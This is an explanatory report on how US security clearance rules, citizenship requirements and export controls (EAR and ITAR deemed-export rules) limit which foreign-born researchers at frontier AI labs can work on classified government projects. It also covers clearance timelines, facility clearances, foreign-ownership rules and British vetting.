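# Security clearance and citizenship requirements in the workforces of AI labs

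## Why classified work is a problem for an international workforce

Companies that do classified work for the US government must staff it with people who hold security clearances, which the government grants, with rare exceptions, only to US citizens. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, recruit from all over the world. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since 2024, more AI companies have agreed to supply models for classified use, so a researcher's citizenship now affects which of a lab's projects they can join.

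In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher from Hyderabad earns a doctorate in the United States and joins a frontier lab on an H-1B, the temporary visa for skilled workers. Her four-person team improves how the lab's model reads long documents. Her teammates are a colleague who grew up in Ohio, another who came from China as a student and became a US citizen in 2019, and a Frenchman with a green card. The lab then agrees to adapt the model for intelligence analysts, who will use it on classified reports. All four read the same code and error logs before the project starts, but afterwards the most important errors appear in documents that only some of them are allowed to see.

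The colleague from Ohio is a citizen by birth, so he can apply through the lab for a security clearance, a government decision that a person may see classified information up to a stated level. The naturalized citizen can apply on the same formal terms, although investigators will ask about his relatives and other ties in China. The Frenchman is a permanent resident, so he may live and work in the country indefinitely, but he cannot ordinarily hold a clearance. Under export-control law he is a "US person", as are citizens, refugees and people with asylum. The researcher from Hyderabad is a visa holder and cannot ordinarily hold a clearance either. Under export-control law she is a "foreign person", which can bar her from some unclassified technology as well. Another kind of work visa, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, would not change this.

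A foreign researcher may wait a long time for a green card. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked at the waits for one common type, which goes to people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. According to CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, Indian applicants whose cases came up in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years, while a Chinese applicant could expect to wait about four. Permanent residents must then ordinarily wait another five years to apply for citizenship, so an Indian researcher could apply about 16 years after joining the green-card queue, and a Chinese researcher after about nine. Newer arrivals may wait even longer. CSET also cites a projection by the Cato Institute, a think tank, that Indians who joined the queue in 2018 face a wait of 54 years.

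Under Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, officials mark information Confidential if its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Clearances have the same three levels, and a person with a Secret clearance may see Secret and Confidential material but not Top Secret. Some intelligence is also kept in separate compartments, each with its own list of people allowed to see it.

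Under the need-to-know rule, even a person with the right clearance sees only the classified information that their task requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told the journalist Erik German that an analyst who works on Iraq, for example, has no business reading covert reports on Chinese military technology. Under the same rule, the colleague from Ohio could not come back to the team's weekly meeting and describe the report on which the model failed.

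### How frontier labs came to do classified work

Anthropic entered classified work early, through a 2024 deal with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud servers hosting its model Claude for government users. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that until early 2026 Claude was one of very few language models approved for the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) calls it the only one. Other companies' models reached military staff more easily, through GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its personnel commercial chatbots. More than a million people signed on, but as of April 2026 the platform handled only unclassified work.

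Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not power domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued. The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors, and by early May it had signed agreements to use AI models in classified systems with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Elon Musk's SpaceX and the startup Reflection, according to the Washington Examiner. Within two years, classified work had gone from a niche that one lab occupied almost alone to ordinary business for much of the industry.

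Such an agreement can leave most of a lab's employees with no exposure to classified information. German describes the usual technical arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation. The classified documents stay in a separate library. When an analyst asks a question, software finds the relevant passages and gives them to a commercial model on secure servers, and many systems erase the exchange when the session ends. The model never trains on the documents, so the researchers who built it can keep improving it without a clearance. Citizenship starts to matter when lab engineers have to work inside the secure system, for instance to find out why the model misreads a particular kind of report. It would matter much more if agencies began to train models on secret data, an idea the Pentagon was reportedly discussing in early 2026, because the people who prepare training data and study the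 results usually have to look at that material.

### Who does AI research in the United States

How much these limits affect a lab depends on who works there. The most quoted figure comes from CSET, which reported in July 2023 that at least 70% of top AI researchers at US institutions were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Its analysts looked at researchers who had published AI papers from those institutions between 2010 and 2021, and listed the 100 with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. The lists overlap and together hold 217 people. Using résumés, biographies and online profiles, the analysts found that at least 152 of them were foreign-born or foreign-educated, including 50 from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan.

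A larger body of evidence comes from MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025. It tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth to a quarter of submissions, and used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. Its *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reported that, at the 2019 conference, people with foreign first degrees produced two-thirds of the top-tier work at US institutions. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reported that, by the 2022 conference, researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of the top tier at US institutions, up from 58% in 2019.

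A later article, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), co-written by someone who had worked on the original tracker, gives the 2019 split between the two countries. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives the 2022 split. In March 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to the 2025 conference.

| NeurIPS conference | Sample, worldwide | US-based researchers with a US first degree | US-based researchers with a Chinese first degree |
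|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 675 authors | 31% | 27% |
| 2022 | random sample from 2,671 papers | 37% | 38% |
| 2025 | almost 4,000 authors of 600 papers | about 35% | about 35% |

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, the newest and largest count, appeared in September 2026 and covers more than 10,000 authors from the same 2025 conference. It found that the Chinese-educated share of US-based authors had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022, which would put it near 42% if the starting point was the 38% above. The Economist's figure, in the table's last row, implies a small fall. Both counts followed MacroPolo's method, so the difference probably lies in the samples, and the direction of the trend since 2022 is uncertain. In each year of the table, however, between 60% and 70% of the researchers at US institutions had no American first degree.

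Evidence about individual companies is thinner and more mixed. The Economist traced 483 people whom OpenAI credited on GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which probably lowers the share. A leaked list of the researchers in Meta's new "superintelligence lab" described half of them as coming from China.

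Visa filings suggest that two frontier labs are recruiting more foreign staff. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 and OpenAI's from 20 to 63, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026), while Google's fell by 64%. Both increases came despite a $100,000 fee that President Donald Trump placed on new H-1B petitions in September 2025. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, called the fee a rounding error for a lab that wants a few hundred elite researchers and has billions in fresh capital. The numbers are small relative to the labs' total staff, and an application may be for a promotion or transfer rather than a new hire. Still, OpenAI was filing for more foreign staff in the same months that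 it moved toward classified work.

### Why these figures do not show who is ineligible

The 70% figure almost certainly overstates the share of researchers on CSET's lists whom a classified project would shut out. Nobody outside the labs knows what that share is for the labs' own researchers.

A foreign-born researcher may have been an American citizen for decades. Most of the foreign researchers on CSET's lists were over 45, and CSET thinks many probably arrived before 2010, which left time to get a green card and then citizenship. In September 2022, 87% of them still had a US affiliation. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions six years later, 41 of them in companies. These figures don't show how many became citizens, and CSET had no data on citizenship, residency or visas.

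"Foreign-educated" is an even looser term. CSET's searchers looked for a birthplace, a high school or any university degree outside the United States, so an American from Boston with a master's degree from Oxford could be grouped with a newcomer on a visa. MacroPolo's narrower test uses the country of a person's first degree, which can misclassify both immigrants and Americans. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video generator Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but MacroPolo's method would count him as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley. It would count a US citizen who went to college in Toronto as Canadian.

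The samples also differ from the workforce of a frontier lab. About 74% of CSET's leading researchers held university posts when they published the work that put them on the lists, and by 2022 most were late in their careers or retired. MacroPolo's first tracker included graduate students. Samples drawn from conference papers may also leave out many lab researchers. The Economist points out that America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, while Chinese academics have strong career reasons to present at NeurIPS.

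Counts that do use legal status cover groups other than lab staff. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) says that non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates at US universities. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that H-1B holders make up 4.3% of the national AI workforce. That figure covers a far wider range of jobs than research, and it leaves out green-card holders and people on other visas, who are also mostly ineligible for clearances. The non-citizen share at any one lab could fall almost anywhere between the two figures. Labs could calculate their shares from personnel files, but Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that company-level figures are not public.

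Nearly half of new PhDs are non-citizens, and for the two largest foreign groups, getting from a visa to citizenship takes nine years or more. A classified project would therefore probably exclude mostly researchers in the first decade of their careers. The senior immigrants who lead their teams may well be citizens. This is an inference from national figures, and a lab that hires mainly experienced people could look different.

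Three bodies of law govern what a lab may do with an international team. Clearance rules determine which people may see classified information and which companies may handle it. Export controls, mainly the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), can require a license before a lab shares certain unclassified technology with a foreign colleague, even inside the United States. Employment law limits how far a lab may consider citizenship or national origin when hiring and assigning work.

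## How people and companies are cleared for classified work

The government has to clear both the naturalized citizen in the earlier example and his lab before he can join the lab's intelligence project. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, usually does both. It makes 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions about individuals, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

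President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12968, *Access to Classified Information* (1995), set the basic conditions for access. Officials must have investigated the person and found them eligible, the person must need the information for their task, and they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Companies follow a more detailed regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

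### Sponsorship and the questionnaire

The naturalized researcher cannot apply for a clearance himself. His lab has to request it, after deciding that he needs classified information to carry out a classified contract. The lab must keep such requests to the minimum, and the regulation bars it from building up a "cache" of cleared employees. It therefore cannot clear all its American researchers in case a project comes along, and a citizen who works only on commercial products will normally have no clearance. The lab can request a clearance for a new hire before the first day of work if it has made a written offer, the candidate has accepted in writing, and the job will begin within 45 days of the clearance.

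The researcher first has to show the lab's security officer original or certified proof of US citizenship. This can be a birth certificate, a naturalization certificate or a US passport, and the regulation sets no waiting period after naturalization.

He then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about his addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel and debts, and any drug use or crimes. The security officer reads it only to check that it is complete, and may not use the answers for anything else or share them inside the company, even with his manager. Under Clinton's order he must also agree in writing that investigators may obtain his bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records while he has access and for three years afterwards. They may use that consent only on certain grounds, such as credible evidence that he is passing secrets to a foreign power or has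 money he cannot explain.

A simpler form is slowly replacing this one. The Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee vetting, described the change in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). DCSA began using the new form in April 2026 and had collected just over 300 by the end of June. It is due to use the form for all vetting by September 2027.

### How officials decide

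The investigation has one standard for Confidential and Secret access and another for Top Secret. Investigators start with automated checks of records, then hold interviews if something needs explaining. Some agencies add a polygraph test. A separate official, the adjudicator, reads the file and makes the decision under Security Executive Agent Directive 4. This directive, issued by the Director of National Intelligence, contains the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017).

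The 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. The adjudicator weighs favorable and unfavorable facts from the person's whole life rather than adding up points. For an old drug offense, for example, the adjudicator considers how serious it was, how long ago it happened, how old the person was and how likely the person is to do it again.

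An adjudicator may approve an applicant only if access is clearly consistent with US interests, and must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. A single concern can be enough to refuse a clearance. In effect, the burden is on the applicant to show that he is a safe choice.

Lying on the questionnaire is itself grounds for denying a clearance, and refusing to answer investigators' lawful questions normally leads to denial. The researcher is therefore much better off declaring an uncle who might raise concerns than leaving him out. If officials deny the researcher a clearance, he can ask for the review that Clinton's order provides, but the directive gives him no right to challenge the decision in court.

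### Foreign relatives, foreign property and second passports

Under the directive, the government does not discriminate by national origin when it decides who is eligible. But the directive's guideline on foreign influence affects people with foreign origins most. Henderson (2019), writing for a firm that helps applicants, said it particularly affects naturalized citizens, the children of immigrants, and people who marry foreigners or keep close contact with them.

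A relative abroad counts against an applicant if the contact creates a heightened risk that someone will exploit, pressure or coerce the applicant. The adjudicator also considers the country, including whether its government is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. Two researchers with equally close ties to their mothers could get different decisions if one mother lives in Toronto and the other in Shanghai.

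If the naturalized researcher calls his parents in Nanjing every week, he cannot use the mitigating condition for casual and infrequent contact. He can still argue that his parents are retired schoolteachers with no link to the state, so nobody is likely to make him choose between them and the United States. He can also point to his wife, children and career in America, because the guidelines allow for ties so deep and long-standing that he would resolve any conflict in favor of the United States. This second argument is stronger for someone who has lived in the country for 20 years than for someone who naturalized last spring.

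A substantial house, business or investment abroad raises a similar concern, because a foreign government could threaten to take it. The owner can answer that it is worth too little to be used as leverage. A half share in their parents' apartment would probably matter less to a researcher with a large salary and stock in an American lab than to someone with no other savings.

The same guideline can also affect Americans by birth. It covers anyone who shares the applicant's home, whatever their citizenship, and it lists professional associates and friends as well as relatives. An American-born engineer at a frontier lab may work every day with citizens of India, China and France. Such contact counts only if it creates a heightened risk, so ordinary teamwork is unlikely to disqualify the engineer, who may nevertheless have more foreign contacts to explain than one at a traditional defense contractor.

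Under the guideline on foreign preference, holding a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify an applicant, and neither does using the rights that come with it. The concern is a conflict with US interests or an attempt to hide something. Under the previous guidelines, from 2005, exercising foreign citizenship could itself disqualify someone. ClearanceJobs' *New Dual Citizenship Guideline Security Clearance Eligibility* (2017) describes this as the one major change in the present guidelines.

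If the Frenchman on the team becomes a US citizen, he can therefore keep his French passport and still seek a clearance. He must disclose the passport when the rules require it and use his US passport to enter and leave the United States. French citizenship he has had since birth is easy to excuse. Applying for a new foreign citizenship after naturalizing, or taking a job with a foreign government, would be harder to excuse. If there is a conflict, being willing to give up the foreign citizenship counts in his favor.

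### The exception for non-citizens

None of these mitigating arguments helps the researcher from Hyderabad, or the Frenchman until he becomes a citizen. The eCFR regulation requires companies to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require access to classified information.

The only exception is the Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for a particular government contract. The government rarely grants it. The person must have unique or unusual skills urgently needed for the contract, no American who is cleared or could be cleared may be readily available, and a senior official of the contracting agency must approve. A leading AI researcher might well have such skills, but the requirement that no such American be readily available is harder to meet at a lab that employs many Americans.

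Even a successful applicant gets much less than a clearance. The authorization does not cover:

- Top Secret information
- intelligence information
- nuclear weapons information in the categories that the law calls Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data
- information about secure communications, such as codes and encryption equipment
- information that another government supplied
- anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country
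- NATO information, unless the person comes from a member country, has a certificate from it and is working on a NATO contract

The example project is for intelligence analysts, so the researcher from Hyderabad could not join it under the authorization, however rare her skills. She might be able to join a project on Secret maintenance records for army vehicles if officials had approved those records for release to India. The Frenchman would need the same approval for France. Two equally good colleagues could therefore get different answers because of U.S. relations with their governments.

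DCSA may give a citizen temporary eligibility while the investigation continues, normally for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up. The regulation excludes non-citizens from temporary eligibility.

### Admission to a program and continuous vetting

A favorable decision makes the naturalized researcher eligible for access, but the lab may show him classified material only after he signs the nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness, and only if he needs the material for his work. Access to intelligence compartments and special access programs, which have extra restrictions, requires a further decision by the agency that controls them. That agency can require its own briefing or polygraph. A researcher with a Top Secret clearance may still have to wait while a program office considers his nomination.

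Some frontier labs now hire specialists for this work. The advertisement for OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a "high-volume operational queue" of clearance checks, program nominations, visit requests and briefings. The specialist also debriefs employees who leave a program and guides them through the events they must report. Applicants must already be eligible for Top Secret information and have current access to intelligence compartments. The advertisement doesn't give the number of cleared staff, but the high volume suggests more than a handful.

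The researcher's access ends when the project does. If he stays at the lab and needs access again, the lab can usually restore it without a new investigation. Another employer can rely on the same clearance, as long as no serious new problem has appeared. Within the Pentagon, accepting an already cleared person at a new organization takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A cleared researcher is therefore worth more to a rival lab with defense work than an equally good one who would have to start with the questionnaire.

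Officials keep checking employees for as long as they hold a clearance. They used to reinvestigate people at fixed intervals, commonly every five years. Under continuous vetting, computers continually search criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when something turns up. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped taking orders for the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. The lab must also report adverse information about its cleared employees, so those whose careers benefit from a clearance can have a reason to keep quiet.

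An open alert can hold up an employee's move to a new program even while they keep working on the old one. Industry representatives complained about this to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) at a 2026 advisory committee meeting, according to the trade news site ClearanceJobs. About 984,000 contractor employees are in the system, and the companies had no reliable timetable for when alerts would be resolved.

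### How long a clearance takes

At the same meeting, DCSA gave average times for company employees who apply for a first clearance.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision by an adjudicator | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

A lab that requests a Top Secret clearance in January can therefore expect an answer around the beginning of September. The longest stage comes after the investigators finish. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives an average of 9 to 12 months for people applying to work at intelligence agencies, but that includes steps, such as medical checks, that a lab's employee may not face.

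Government-wide figures are lower, but they cover only the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA's investigations in April to June 2026 took an average of 57 days for the group that includes Secret cases and 82 days for the group that includes Top Secret. The council's targets for the whole process are 40 and 75 days, respectively. The industry totals in the table are about five and three times those targets.

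Older statistics are hard to compare with these because officials used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Leaving out those cases, the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gave 44 days for Secret investigations and 57 for Top Secret at the end of March, the fastest since 2012. The averages published since then are longer partly because they include every case.

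The backlog has shrunk greatly since its peak but has recently begun to grow again. ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026) puts DCSA's pending investigations at 725,000 in April 2018, just over 290,000 in September 2024 and about 100,000 in January 2026. For April to June, the council's main report gives 121,000, while its supplement gives more than 152,000. The supplement attributes the rise partly to new requests from the military and other agencies, and partly to continuous vetting. Alerts that needed follow-up tripled during the quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

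The gap between those two official totals is a reason to be cautious about all the figures. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found significant problems with the reliability of clearance data. In 2026 GAO added that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every phase of the clearance process, and that first Top Secret clearances had taken longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The faster investigations of 2026 break from that trend, but they're recent.

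DCSA hopes that AI will speed up vetting further. Mark Nehmer, a DCSA official, said that software can cut parts of the vetting of people and companies from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). He said the software makes many very small decisions and brings the results to a human. Complete cases still take months on average.

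A more established tool already automates the decision in simple cases and can save weeks of manual review. The council wants 68 agencies to use it, and 39 had adopted it by mid-2026. The adjudicator's stage is now the longest, so automating more of it could help a good deal. The colleague from Ohio, with a clean record and no family abroad, would probably benefit first. A person will still want to read a file that lists parents in Nanjing and an uncle in the army, so automation could widen the difference in waiting time between two citizens on the same team.

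### How a company gets a facility clearance

A lab needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before any of its employees can see classified information on its contracts. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the lab cannot apply on its own and needs a sponsor, which can be a government agency with a contract to offer or a company that already has a clearance. The lab must also be organized under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct.

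Three people at the lab must obtain and keep clearances: the senior management official, who is in charge; the facility security officer, who runs the security program; and the official responsible for insider threats. The last two must be US citizens. A foreign chief executive would be a serious obstacle, because the executive in charge needs a clearance. Other directors and executives are a smaller problem. DCSA can agree to formally exclude some of them from classified information, so a foreign co-founder could in principle stay on the board.

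The judge in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon noted that DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, August 27, 2026). That is more than twice the current average for clearing one of the company's employees to the same level. DCSA granted the clearance before the government acted against Anthropic at the end of February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by August 2024.

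When DCSA cleared Anthropic, the company already had the usage limits that it and the Pentagon later disagreed about. The judge cited the clearance as a sign that the Pentagon had not then regarded those limits as a security risk. But DCSA's vetting examined whether Anthropic could protect secrets, which is a separate issue from the later dispute over how the military might use its product.

The order also mentions government approvals of Anthropic's software. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. Such an authorization concerns the security of a system and does not allow engineers to read classified files. The Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

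A company with a facility clearance needs further approval to keep classified documents in its offices. Without it, the company's cleared staff have to work at a government site or at another contractor's. Labs that want to do this work in their own offices must build special rooms. OpenAI's advertisement for *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC* describes a job helping to build secure facilities and get government accreditation for them, as part of a program that includes Washington and San Francisco. It refers to Intelligence Community Directive 705, the standard for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence. The location of such a room affects who can do the work, since a cleared researcher in San Francisco is of limited use to a project whose only approved room is in Washington.

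### Limits on foreign ownership and control

To decide whether a company is under foreign control, DCSA looks at whether a foreign investor, lender or government could use its power over the company to get classified information or disrupt a classified contract. A lab can employ hundreds of foreigners without being under foreign control in this legal sense. The company has to disclose its foreign connections on a standard form. DCSA considers the foreign country's record of espionage, the size and nature of the stake, and the sensitivity of the information the company would receive. Large debts to foreigners, or heavy dependence on foreign income, can raise the same concern even if foreigners buy no shares.

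A company with foreign investors can still be cleared for classified work. The eCFR regulation provides remedies that get stricter as the investor's power grows.

| Position of the foreign investor | Possible remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares, with no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board identifies the investor and certifies that it will not have access to classified information |
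| Has a right to a board seat, without control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Controls the company and keeps a voice in running it | Special security agreement | The investor may have only a minority on the board, and access to the most sensitive information often needs a separate finding that it serves the national interest |
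| Controls the company but gives up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the investor's shares, and the company can compete for any classified contract |

A Gulf state's investment fund with a small stake in a lab and no board seat would probably fall in the first row. Under any of the other three arrangements, the company must have a technology control plan. The plan describes how the company will keep non-citizen staff and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see, with measures such as distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas.

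Ownership checks, until now required mainly for classified work, may soon apply much more widely. On May 7, 2026, the Pentagon proposed requiring many contractors and subcontractors with only unclassified contracts to disclose their owners to DCSA and, where necessary, limit foreign influence, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). If the rule takes effect, a lab that sells the military a chatbot for unclassified work could have to answer questions about its investors.

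### How the British rules differ

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, where a different vetting system applies. In Britain, too, an employer or government body has to sponsor the applicant. Officials pay close attention to how long the applicant has lived in the country because they need a history they can check. They normally look for about five years of residence for Security Check clearance, the usual level for Secret material, and about ten for Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to Top Secret material. They can make exceptions.

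Foreign nationals can undergo British vetting, although the government reserves some posts, particularly in intelligence, for British citizens. An Indian researcher who has lived in London for six years could be a candidate for Security Check clearance without a British passport, while a British citizen just back from a decade in California might have difficulty because of the time abroad. In the United States, an American returning from abroad could apply at once, but the Indian researcher would have to become a citizen first.

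A British clearance does not make someone at Google DeepMind eligible for American classified work. Only companies located in the United States and organized under its laws can hold a US facility clearance, so a London office cannot hold one. A British researcher who transfers to California counts as a non-citizen for clearance purposes, as a French or Indian researcher would.

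## When showing technology to a colleague counts as an export

Most work at a frontier lab is unclassified, so the researcher from Hyderabad can do it without a clearance, but export-control law may still bar her from some of it. A colleague who emails controlled design data to an engineer in Bangalore is exporting it to India. If the researcher reads the same file on his screen in San Francisco, the law treats that as an export to India too, because she could use the knowledge or pass it on there. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

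Two departments have separate versions of the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with civilian as well as military uses. The State Department applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data about them. The two departments define a foreign person in nearly the same way, but they can assign the same person to different countries.

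### The Commerce Department's rule

The EAR version applies to technology and to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It excludes object code, the form that computers run, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* in the text of August 17, 2026. A foreign researcher may therefore be free to run a program whose source code the lab cannot show her. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so it includes unpublished drawings for making a chip but not the chip itself.

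The EAR doesn't cover published information, or information from patents, university courses or fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The researcher from Hyderabad can read any published paper on chip design. Training methods that a lab keeps secret for commercial reasons are unlikely to qualify as fundamental research.

A lab "releases" technology when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or learns it in conversation or in writing. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. Hearing an engineer explain a server's design may count as a release, but walking past the closed server cabinet does not. A lab that knowingly gives a foreign colleague the password or key to an encrypted file needs the same permission as it would to give her the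 contents. Storing the properly encrypted file where she could reach it is not a release.

The deemed export rule does not apply to US persons, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that naturalized citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

For everyone else, BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada and then moved to California on a work visa counts as Canadian.

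The lab then has to find out whether it needs a license, and often it does not. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items it restricts for particular reasons and destinations. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99, and a lab can usually share them with foreign staff unless the person comes from an embargoed country or is on a government blacklist.

Suppose a supplier sends the team unpublished design data that companies may export freely to Britain but not to India. The three US persons on the team and a British colleague on a work visa can read it at once. The researcher from Hyderabad has to wait for a license, unless an exception in the EAR covers her, and the lab must keep her away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Each application concerns one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might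 end up somewhere else. Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a license, but Just Security found no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

### The State Department's stricter version

The ITAR apply the same idea to technical data about weapons and other "defense articles". The data can be released in the same ways, such as by showing someone a drawing or talking in the corridor, and US persons are again exempt. But the State Department treats a release to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident. This rule was still in the copy of the regulations that the legal database Lexaris stored in September 2026.

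A researcher who grew up in Shanghai, gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian and now works in San Francisco on a visa is Canadian under the EAR but both Canadian and Chinese under the ITAR. The difference can decide whether she gets a license. The January 2025 text of the ITAR, as reproduced by FindLaw, set a policy of denial for China, Belarus, Burma, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Just Security confirmed in July 2026 that the policy applies to Chinese nationals at AI labs.

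According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Regulations to Be Amended*, the State Department has proposed counting only a person's current citizenships and residencies, on the grounds that a release should not automatically be an export to a country where the person formerly held either status. The September 2026 text still counted former ones.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce | State |
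| What the deemed-export rule covers | Technology and source code | Technical data about defense articles |
| Country that counts | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship held now or in the past, and every current permanent residency |
| Chinese nationals without a green card | May get a license, case by case | Policy of denial |

Both sets of rules stop applying to a foreign colleague on the day they receive a green card. Neither applies to the naturalized citizen on the team, though he held Chinese citizenship for most of his life. Chinese and Indian colleagues still in the long green-card queue remain subject to the deemed-export rule until their cards arrive.

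### Source code and model weights

Governments can classify AI models, algorithms and training data as either software or technology, according to the research institute SIPRI. Code is the easiest case for a lab. Unpublished training code is source code, so it is subject to the EAR, and showing it to a foreign person is a deemed export. Whether the lab needs a license depends on how BIS classifies the code and on the person's country. Foreign researchers routinely write such code at frontier labs, so most of it probably needs no license for most of them.

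The ITAR are unlikely to cover a lab's general-purpose software just because the Pentagon buys it. Their definition of "specially designed" excludes software that a company developed for general use, with no particular weapon in mind, if documents from the time show this. A lab that wrote software for one type of missile could not rely on that exclusion. The more closely a lab adapts its product to a weapon, the more likely some of the work is to be closed to foreign colleagues, even if none of it is classified.

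Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the lab's permission. President Joe Biden's administration tried to control them directly in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed models, which their developers do not publish, if training took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also covered some weights that companies produced abroad with controlled American chips, including versions fine-tuned later.

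The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as rescinded but adds that the legal authority behind it survives. However, the provision on foreign-made weights was still in the text of the EAR in August 2026. Labs can ignore the rule in practice for now, but an administration that decided to enforce it would not have to write a new one from scratch.

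### When a model's answer is itself controlled

The government may control what a model writes even if it never controls the model itself. Khawam and Schnabel argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that existing law covers some of a model's answers. Both sets of export rules define controlled information by its content. A missile guidance diagram drawn by an engineer is technical data, and the definition doesn't exempt the same diagram when a chatbot produces it.

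If the researcher from Hyderabad asks an unreleased model about a radar component and gets a textbook explanation, nobody has exported anything controlled. If the answer contains unpublished design details that the ITAR cover, she has received technical data, and the lab has made a deemed export to India. The lab would need to judge each answer separately, and the same answer might be lawful to show to one reader but not another.

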